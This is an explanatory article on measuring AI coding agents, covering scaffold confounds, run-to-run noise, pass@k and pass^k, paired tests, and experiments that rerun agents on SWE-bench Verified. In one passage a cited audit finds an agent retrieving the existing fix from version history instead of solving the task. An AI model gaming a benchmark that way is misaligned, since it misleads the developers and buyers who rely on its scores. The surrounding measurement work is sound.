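# Noise, Calibration and Confounding in the Evaluation of Multi-Component AI Agents

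## What goes into an agent's score, and what can disturb it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or searching the web. It keeps going until it finishes a task or reaches a limit. Developers and buyers compare agents by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each one is solved, and the score is usually the percentage solved. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most studied benchmarks for coding agents, has 500 tasks. Each starts from a real problem report in an open-source Python project, and the agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass.

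Several things together produce an agent's score. The *model* is the trained language model, without the software around it. The *scaffold* is the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, memory, prompts and a control loop. A *component* is any part of the scaffold that a developer can add, remove or change. The *evaluation harness* is the software and machines that give the agent its tasks, run it and record the results. A *grader*, which may be a program, a person or a language model, turns the agent's work into a score. A language model used as a grader is called a *judge*. A *run* is one pass of an agent over the whole task set. Many writers call the scaffold a "harness", which makes it easy to confuse with the evaluation harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and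 scaffold working together.

### One task from start to score

For each SWE-bench task, the evaluation harness starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's code from before the fix. The scaffold sends the model the problem report, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it and puts the output into the next prompt. This repeats until the model submits a patch or runs out of steps. The grader then applies the patch and runs the tests.

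An agent's score depends partly on how much RAM, processor time and running time its container allows, and laboratories set these limits differently. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings ranging from strict enforcement of each task's recommended allowance to no cap. The agent scored 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented container crashes, reducing infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra resources made the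 test easier by letting the agent install large packages and run heavy test suites. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores differed by 1.54 points between the baseline and five times the RAM.

Next the scaffold builds the prompt. Its developers have decided what the instructions say, which tools to offer, how much of the earlier work to include, and when to retry or stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that published scores identify the model but leave these choices out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

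The model's reply varies too. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, normally choosing each one with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 does not make an agent repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) still found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs at that setting. Small differences grow because each different token changes the context for the next, as Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

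The same model may behave differently when a laboratory rents it from another company. Epoch AI sent one set of science questions to several open models through many providers and met rate-limit errors, empty replies and answers cut off early. One provider never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers also update their systems without notice. Anthropic's engineers saw pass rates shift with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the servers, though they had not measured this formally.

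Tool calls make an agent's score depend on outside conditions that can change from day to day, such as whether a package server is running or a web page contains the answer. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, audited attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. It found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the restriction also blocked honest uses of the internet.

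The grader can also disturb a score. Tests written for one particular fix can reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently, and tests that check too little can accept an incomplete one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, counting both kinds of fault as well as incomplete or misleading instructions. A fixed test suite tends to repeat its mistakes, but when a model grades the work or plays the part of a customer, the choice of that model can also differ between laboratories.

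### Three problems behind a three-point gap

Suppose an agent solves 250 of the 500 tasks, a score of 50%. Its developers update it and run the benchmark once more, and this time the agent solves 265, or 53%. They would like to say that the update made the agent better at fixing bugs, and perhaps which part of the update did it.

Chance may have produced the gap. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the single-run score of an unchanged agent on these same 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a second run of the old version might also have reached 53%. The *noise floor* is the standard deviation of the score, in percentage points, across repeated runs of the same agent with nothing changed. It partly determines the evaluation's *resolution*, the smallest true difference that an evaluation of a given size can reliably detect. More runs help because the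 standard deviation of an average of independent runs shrinks with the square root of their number, so a noise floor of 1.5 points becomes 0.5 points for the average of nine runs.

The grader may also be rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose the update only made the agent better at finding the original fix in the version history, so that it passes the tests on 15 more tasks but is no better at repairing bugs. If the developers ran both versions a hundred times, the averages would settle near 50% and 53%. They would have strong evidence of a difference, but in something they did not mean to measure. They need *calibration*, which means checking the grader against work of known quality and correcting for the errors they find.

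The update may also have changed several parts at once, for example by introducing both a new model and a search tool. This is *confounding*, where a difference in scores can't be assigned to one cause because several changed together. Even if the difference is real and the grader is sound, there are at least three possible explanations: the new model, the search tool, or the two together.

| What the update did | Old model, no tool | New model, no tool | Old model, tool | New model, tool |
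|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model added 5 points, tool cost 2 | 50% | 55% | 48% | 53% |
| Tool added 3 points, model nothing | 50% | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| Only the combination helped | 50% | 50% | 50% | 53% |

The developers have seen only the outer two columns of scores, which are the same in every row. Rerunning the old and new versions makes those scores more precise but doesn't fill in the middle columns. For that, the developers must build and measure the missing combinations, for instance by an *ablation*, which removes one component and measures again with everything else held fixed. The last row shows an *interaction*, which is how much one component's effect depends on whether another is present.

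So more runs help with random variation but not with the other two problems. They help only partly, because repeating the same 500 tasks can't show how the agent would do on different ones. Jarmak warns that extra runs can give a more precise estimate for the wrong population of tasks.

### Reliability and validity

A thermometer stuck at 37 °C gives perfectly repeatable readings but is useless for detecting a fever. If a thermometer's readings vary but are right on average, a nurse can take several and average them.

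*Reliability* is how far a score or ranking would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under conditions meant to be equivalent. NCME's *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes it similarly, as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. *Validity* is how far a score supports a claim based on it, so it is a property of the claim and not of the test. For example, a score of 53% may be good evidence that an agent passes these tests but poor evidence that it repairs software. Random variation reduces reliability. Validity is reduced by a bad grader, and also by confounding when the claim is that one part of the agent caused the gain.

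Like the stuck thermometer, a coding agent can be consistent and wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared how often the agent submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 attempts, and 44% of them passed. On 19 of the tasks, it submitted a patch every time and failed every time. Failed patches for the same task also resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, which Mehta takes as a sign that the agent kept repeating one misreading of the problem. That comparison is rather loose, since two attempts at the same bug will often touch the same code anyway. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on submissions, at 70%, but second on patches that passed, at 50%. Serious leaderboards do run the tests,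 as Mehta concedes, but a company monitoring an agent at work often has no test for each fix and relies on whether the agent finished.

"Conditions meant to be equivalent" can mean several things. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* sets out the terms laboratory science uses for them. *Repeatability* conditions keep the procedure, operators, equipment and place the same over a short time. *Intermediate precision* allows a longer time and some changes, such as new calibrations, in the same place. *Reproducibility* conditions include different places and operators. For an agent, these correspond roughly to a rerun the same night on the same machines, a rerun a month later after the provider has updated its servers, and a run by another laboratory. The noise floor covers only the variation between same-night reruns, and scores from two laboratories will usually differ by more than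 that.

These ideas are much older than AI agents. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, states that measuring presupposes a description of the quantity and a calibrated instrument (JCGM, 2012). Psychological and educational testing developed the concepts of reliability and validity for abilities that nobody can observe directly. Machine learning researchers later relearned some of this. Jarmak reports that Henderson and colleagues showed in 2017 that unreported choices of random seed could make ordinary fluctuation look like a record result in reinforcement learning. A year later, Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) places repeated-run studies of coding agents in the same line of work.

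### One attempt or several

A score also depends on how many attempts count. Suppose an agent solves a given task with probability p on each independent attempt. Then, for that task:

- **pass@1** = p, the chance that one attempt succeeds;
- **pass@k** = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds;
- **pass^k** = pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The benchmark score is the average of the chosen quantity over all tasks. With one attempt, all three are equal. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. Pass@k suits a setting where someone can check several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a customer-service agent that has to get it right every time.

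In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator makes n attempts at a task, counts c successes, and asks what fraction of the possible groups of k attempts would have qualified. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimates are:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator for pass@k, a measure they took from Kulal and colleagues. Chen and colleagues warn against substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the formula, because this biases the estimate. If p = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 75%, but an evaluator who makes two attempts and substitutes c/n will get 62.5% on average. The same substitution overestimates pass^2, giving 37.5% on average when the true value is 25%.

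Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts, as a measure of the reliability of agents that handle shop and airline customers. An agent's reliability differs from the reliability of its score, because an evaluation can measure an erratic agent very precisely. In the shop tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If the chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and weak on others.

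Agents with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. One agent that scores 50% on 500 tasks might solve the same 250 every time. Its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 50%, and its score never changes between runs. Another might have an even chance on every task, which gives it a pass@3 of 87.5%, a pass^3 of 12.5% and a noise floor of about 2.2 points. A three-point gain would be a clear improvement for the first agent but could easily be luck for the second. Mehta's agents were closer to the first kind, with results clustered at five successes out of five or none.

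### A claim about the model or about the agent

People read a score like 53% in two main ways. An *agent claim* is that this model, with this scaffold and these settings, solves about 53% of these tasks. A *model claim* is that the score is due to the model, which should keep its advantage over rival models in other software. What counts as error depends on the claim. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American standards for educational and psychological testing, treats as error any variation in a score that does not fit the definition of what is being measured.

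Zhang and colleagues collected SWE-bench Pro leaderboard figures in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. A buyer choosing a coding product wants the score to include this 9.5-point difference, since the scaffold is part of what they are buying. For a researcher ranking models, the difference is a disturbance, and it is larger than the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models within SEAL.

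This distinction also determines how much confounding matters to the developers with their 53%. If they intend to ship the whole update, they need to know that the gain is real and that the grader rewards the right thing, but not which part of the update helped. They also need to know which part helped if they want to announce that the new model is better.

Zhang and colleagues argue that only the agent reading is well defined. That seems slightly too strong, because a claim about a model is also well defined if it names the scaffold, or range of scaffolds, it covers. Epoch AI recommends a common scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most AI can do. But a common scaffold also affects the ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares setups that leave more or less of the work to the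 model. Models tied when the scaffold took every critical step, as it does in a common type of commercial setup, and differences between them appeared when the model had to do everything.

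## The statistics of the noise floor: how small a difference can be detected

A benchmark score, whether taken to describe a model or an agent, comes from a limited number of attempts at a limited set of tasks. The score depends partly on chance, because the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and because the benchmark could have included different tasks. These two effects usually differ in size and matter for different questions.

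### Variance from attempts and variance from tasks

Let N be the number of tasks and pᵢ the agent's chance of solving task i. One attempt gives 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is largest, at 0.25, when the agent has an even chance, and zero when it always or never succeeds. If the attempts at different tasks are independent, their variances add. The score is the number of successes divided by N, so its variance is the sum divided by N²:

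- rerunning on the same tasks: Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

Now suppose that the evaluator also draws N new tasks at random from a large pool. Some draws will be easier than others, which adds a second term:

- drawing new tasks: Var(pᵢ) / N

If p̄ is the average chance of success, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus Var(pᵢ) equals p̄(1 − p̄), because the terms in pᵢ² cancel. Dividing by N gives p̄(1 − p̄)/N, the usual binomial formula for the variance of a proportion. An ordinary binomial error bar therefore already accounts for the random selection of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance in the same way, treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

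Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and an agent always solves 200, never solves another 200, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 50%. Only those 100 tasks have results that vary between runs, so the number solved has a variance of 100 × 0.25 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5 tasks, or 1.0 percentage point. The probability of solving a task has a variance of 0.2 across tasks, so the random choice of tasks contributes a standard deviation of √(0.2/500), or 2.0 points.

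| What varies | Standard deviation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | 1.0 points | How much would the score move if the same agent ran again on these tasks? |
| Choice of tasks only | 2.0 points | How far might these 500 tasks be easier or harder than the pool? |
| Both | 2.2 points | How far might a one-run score be from the agent's average over the whole pool? |

The first row is the noise floor, which developers can use to judge whether an update changed their results on this benchmark. A buyer predicting how the agent will do on similar bugs needs the third row. A claim about a model across many scaffolds requires another term for the choice of scaffold, and extra runs in one scaffold can't reduce that term.

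NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the questions in the benchmark and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual confidence interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

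An average score does not show how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency on each question. In an example from NIST, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less from question to question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of variance with a mixed model, a regression that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every AI model. This can give narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about how difficulty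 varies.

A coding agent's results can resemble the 500-task example. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an agent built on a small open model eight times on 128 tasks from Python projects. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. For a score averaged over four runs, the rerun standard deviation was 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 from the binomial formula.

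Developers don't know the pᵢ, but two runs are enough for a first estimate. Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the number of tasks with different results estimates the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In the example, about 50 tasks would disagree, which gives a variance of 25 and again a standard deviation of 5 tasks. This estimate relies on tasks varying independently within a run. If a slow server makes many attempts fail together, scores will vary more than the estimate predicts, so developers should also check the spread of scores across runs once they have several.

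### The gap between two agents

Suppose two agents each have a noise floor of 1.0 point and run once. Their variances add, so the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.4 points. If the agents are equally good on these tasks, 95% of gaps will be smaller than 1.96 × 1.4, or about 2.8 points, so a gap below this limit is unremarkable. The rise from 50% to 53% in the earlier example would be just above the limit. With a noise floor of 1.5 points, the limit would be 4.2 points, and the same rise would be well below it.

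An evaluation that only just reaches this limit will miss many real differences. If one agent is truly 2.8 points better, the measured gap will fall below 2.8 about half the time. Evaluators therefore set two error rates in advance. The significance level α is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, commonly 5%. The *power*, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ, commonly 80%. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, the number of runs for each agent is

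n = 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / Δ)² × σ²

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve with the given probability below it. For the usual error rates, the two values are 1.96 and 0.84, which sum to 2.80. With σ = 1.0 and Δ = 2 points, n = 2 × (2.80/2)² = 3.9, so each agent needs about four runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a one-point difference takes 16 runs per agent. With one run per agent, the smallest detectable difference is about 4 points.

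These run counts depend heavily on the noise floor. Bjarnason and colleagues used the median noise floor from their experiments, 1.5 points, and calculated that detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. The formula also assumes that σ is known. Developers who estimate σ only from the spread of their four whole-run scores have about a 65% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and need one or two more runs to bring that chance back to 80%. When the agents rewrite their own instructions, each trial can produce a different agent, which further increases the number of runs needed.

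Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the real difference. Suppose an update improves the agent by one point, and the developers run each version once. They have about an 11% chance of a significant result. Only gaps above 2.8 points count as significant, so any significant improvement they report will be at least 2.8 times the real one.

### Comparing results task by task

Many evaluators attach a binomial error bar to each agent's score and check whether the bars are far enough apart. In the 500-task example, the error bar is 2.2 points for each agent, so the gap has a standard deviation of 3.2 points and must exceed 6.2 points to count as significant. This threshold is far too strict because it is calculated as if each agent had faced its own random set of tasks.

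If both agents attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract the results task by task and work with the differences. For results x and y on N tasks, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y)] / N

The covariance is large when the same tasks are easy or hard for both agents, as is usually the case for two versions of one agent. If the update in the example changed nothing, the two versions agree on all 400 tasks whose outcomes are certain and disagree on about half of the other 100. The per-task differences then have a variance of 50/500 = 0.1, and their average has a standard deviation of √(0.1/500), or 1.4 percentage points. Pairing here removes the variation due to which tasks were sampled and leaves only the variation between runs, which more runs can reduce.

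For pass-or-fail results from one run of each agent, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If the agents are equally good, each such task is equally likely to favor either one. An agent that rises from 250 to 265 solved tasks might have gained 20 and lost 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. It might instead have gained 65 and lost 50, in which case the figure is about 19%. The two scores alone therefore can't show how strong the evidence of improvement is. With several runs, the evaluator should first average the results for each task, because repeated attempts at one task are not independent tasks.

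A paired comparison is valid only if both agents faced the same task. In one of Jarmak's own designs, one agent received a modified copy of each repository and the other received the original, so the pairing was invalid even though the task names matched.

Looking at individual tasks can also show where a lead comes from. Jarmak found one configuration 0.054 ahead of another, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a family of five tasks. Most of that lead came from a single low score on one task, where the gap was 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the two were level on that task and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035.

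### Related tasks and small task sets

Tasks often come in clusters, such as several bugs in one project or several questions about one passage. An agent that handles a project badly may fail many of the tasks in it, so 20 tasks from one project are weaker evidence of how the agent would do on other projects than 20 tasks from different projects. For each pair of tasks in the same cluster, Miller recommends adding the product of their deviations from the average score to the variance. This tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

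Clustering matters mainly for claims about new tasks. In one experiment, Nguyen compared a modified agent with the original on the same 128 tasks, running each agent four times per task. The modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the original in 97, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. That is 2.9 times the standard deviation of rerun differences, so the two agents very probably differ on these tasks. But the gain may not carry over to other projects, because a test that treated the tasks' 19 projects as the units gave p = 0.04, above the threshold of 0.025 that Nguyen had set beforehand. The small number of projects is a serious limit for SWE-bench Verified too, since its parent benchmark draws on only 12.

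Small task sets also make the usual error bars unreliable. These mostly rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. If an agent solves all or none of 20 tasks, the formula wrongly gives an error bar of zero.

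Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for percentages, or a Bayesian interval. The simplest Bayesian version treats every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely before updating on the results. For 20 successes out of 20, both methods put the lower end of the interval at about 84%. The simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. But when they tried other distributions, it generally did no worse than the usual formula. For small clustered sets, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage.

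Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues advise against them but accept them for benchmarks with thousands of questions. With 500 independent tasks and a score near 50%, these intervals are almost identical to the ones Bowyer and colleagues prefer. The choice between them matters for a score on a 30-task category or for an agent that solves nearly every task.

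### Many comparisons and the best of several runs

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison. A team that tests 20 useless changes, each in a separate experiment, has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α divided by the number of tests, the next with α divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Nguyen used it for four changes to the prompts that a coding agent received, in an experiment with 4,620 attempts. The largest effect was a loss of 2.1 points, with p = 0.11 before the correction and 0.44 after it.

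Reporting only the best of several runs biases the score upward, and an error bar around that run doesn't show the bias. If an agent has a noise floor of 1.0 point, the best of five runs will be on average 1.2 points above its true average, and the best of ten will be 1.5 points above. With a noise floor of 1.5 points, the gaps are 1.7 and 2.3 points. If a team reports the best of five runs for its new agent but runs the old one only once, the new agent will on average appear better even if the two are equally good.

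The same thing happens when a team tries several variants and keeps the winner. Nguyen tried five variants of one agent on 48 tasks, running each task twice, and estimated that if all five had been identical to the original, the best would still have led it by 2.4 points on average. The actual winner led by 6.2 points. In two later rounds, with two variants each, the winners led by 1.0 and 5.2 points. Nguyen then tested each winner once on tasks not used to choose it.

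| Winner | Lead when chosen | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First round | +6.2 points | −0.35 points |
| Second round | +1.0 points | −0.39 points |
| Third round | +5.2 points | +4.10 points |

The third winner is the modified agent that missed the threshold across projects. The second test used different tasks, so part of the change may be due to the tasks rather than the selection. But the selection can't have inflated the second set of figures, so those are the ones to report.

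Evaluators can also bias a comparison by choosing tasks after they have seen the results. In simulations where changes had no effect on any task, Nguyen's rule for accepting a variant passed fewer than 2% of the changes. When the simulated evaluator could drop the worst tasks afterwards, the rule passed 32% to 41% of the changes. Stopping as soon as a result is significant also leads to more false alarms. If a team checks after each of five equal batches of runs, its false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

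### Is repetition worth the cost?

Nine runs of two agents on 500 tasks means 9,000 attempts, and each attempt may involve dozens of calls to a model. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a real burden for university groups. An evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on new tasks. Here is what 2,000 attempts would buy for the agent in the 500-task example, if new tasks had the same mix of difficulty:

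| Use of 2,000 attempts | Variation between reruns | Luck of the task draw | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, four runs | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 tasks, one run | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |

The variation between reruns depends only on the total number of attempts, so adding new tasks reduces it as much as repeating existing ones. New tasks also reduce the variation due to which tasks were sampled, which repeats do not. New tasks are therefore better for estimating how well one agent does in general, if they cost no more than repeats.

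New tasks usually cost much more than repeats. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated 2 million dollars to produce. Repeats also seem more useful for comparing two agents. When both agents run the same tasks, the choice of tasks adds noise to the comparison only to the extent that the gap between their scores varies from task to task, and that variation may be small for two versions of one agent.

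Miller calculates that, in a comparison on 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5, which should halve the variance due to the questions, but mistakenly reduces it by only a third. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the smallest detectable difference would still be about 5.7 points, so beyond ten answers the evaluator needs more questions.

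Noise can be estimated without repeating every run. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran only their unmodified agents three times throughout, applied the resulting noise floors to most of the modified ones, and set a stricter threshold for effects they had measured once. This saves many runs, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be wrong by half. Rerunning only the tasks on which the agent is inconsistent also saves runs, but it can leave out tasks that the agent solves only occasionally. Nguyen points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row.

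Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of answering each question correctly becomes either 0 or 100%. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variance between questions, so the total variance for a single answer stays the same. Repeating the runs would have reduced the variation between attempts, but it can't reduce the variance between questions. The evaluator also ends up measuring a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

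The cost objection is strongest for small differences. Few teams can afford the 36 runs of each agent needed to detect a one-point difference, and many don't need to, because a one-point gain would not change what they do. The objection is much weaker for differences of three points or more, which four runs of each agent are enough to detect even with a noise floor of 1.5.

### When to withhold a verdict

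Jarmak advises developers to write down, before the runs, the smallest improvement that would change their decision. They can then calculate whether the planned evaluation could detect it. If not, they should add runs or tasks, make a narrower claim, or give no verdict.

Suppose the developers in the 500-task example would accept a slower new version only if it gained at least 2 points on this benchmark, and they run each version four times. The average gap has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so its 95% interval extends 1.4 points either way. If the new version comes out 0.5 points ahead, the interval runs from −0.9 to +1.9. All of it is below 2, so the developers can reject the update without knowing whether it helps slightly or does harm. If the new version comes out 3.6 points ahead, the interval starts at 2.2 and they can accept it. If it comes out 1.2 points ahead, the interval runs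 from −0.2 to +2.6, and they should withhold a verdict because that range includes both zero and gains of more than 2 points.

Summarizing that last result as "no significant difference" would mislead many readers into thinking that the versions are equal. Nguyen recorded the third winner as "not confirmed" and noted that the experiment had only about an even chance of confirming a true gain of the required size. The prompt experiment also found no significant effects, but its intervals, adjusted for the four comparisons, still included a loss of 5.1 points from one change and a gain of 3.5 from another. Readers who are given the interval can see which differences remain possible and judge whether any would matter to their decision.

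## Experiments that rerun an unchanged agent

All these thresholds and run counts depend on the noise floor, which evaluators can only measure by running the same agent repeatedly. Bjarnason and colleagues did this with three open models on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote nano-agent themselves, so none of the models could have trained in it. DeepSWE-preview had trained in R2E-Gym.

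Each of the six agents ran at the temperature suggested for its model and again at temperature 0. Each of these 12 settings had ten runs of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives mean scores, with noise floors in brackets.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
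| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points mentioned earlier is the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs in each setting. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its suggested temperature.

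The gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of runs. If scores are roughly normal, ten runs span about 3.1 standard deviations on average and three runs about 1.7. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

An unchanged agent can produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0. The model always picks the token with the highest computed probability, but the computed probabilities vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). The order can change with the hardware, the way a server divides the work and the number of requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost equally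 likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Tools can also add variation, for instance when a slow command hits a time limit.

None of the six agents had a lower noise floor at temperature 0, and four had a higher one. With ten runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview's scores fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, so a developer who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have got a much worse agent with no less noise. Two of the models ran on hardware that the researchers controlled and the third ran through Mistral's service, so the variation was not specific to one provider's servers.

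*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web-development agents, accidentally reran an unchanged agent. It compared an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user, who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched at temperature 0, but one passed and the other failed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) with one model and 104 of 820 (12.7%) with another.

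Under the two-run estimate described earlier, 113 disagreements imply a noise floor of about 0.8 points if tasks vary independently. Here they probably did not, so the true figure is likely to be higher. In one project, all seven tasks that changed went from pass to fail, which took the pass rate from 30% to zero.

### How one token leads to a different solution

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the text of repeated runs token by token. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs diverged at a median of token 5 at the suggested temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32, respectively. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the attempt, so temperature 0 delayed the divergence only slightly.

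In one task, the agent had to make the Paginator class in the web framework Django work with Python's ordinary loops. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then the first run planned to search for the class, while the second planned to check Django's source code. The first guessed which file to search, and the second searched the whole directory. Their prompts then contained different text, and they made different choices from there. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, while the second solved the task.

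This example shows how a small difference can grow, but many runs that diverge early still end in the same result. Measures over several attempts give an idea of how many. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, never solved 47.1%, and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, so its results were mixed on 27.1% of tasks. Its noise floor was lower, at 1.1 points against 1.5, as expected when fewer tasks can change result between runs.

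Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because early differences between runs have more time to grow. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. Both scaffolds kept the full history in the prompt, so the experiment also does not cover agents that summarize the history when it gets long, as many products do. Those summaries could differ from run to run.

### Noise floors of newer agents

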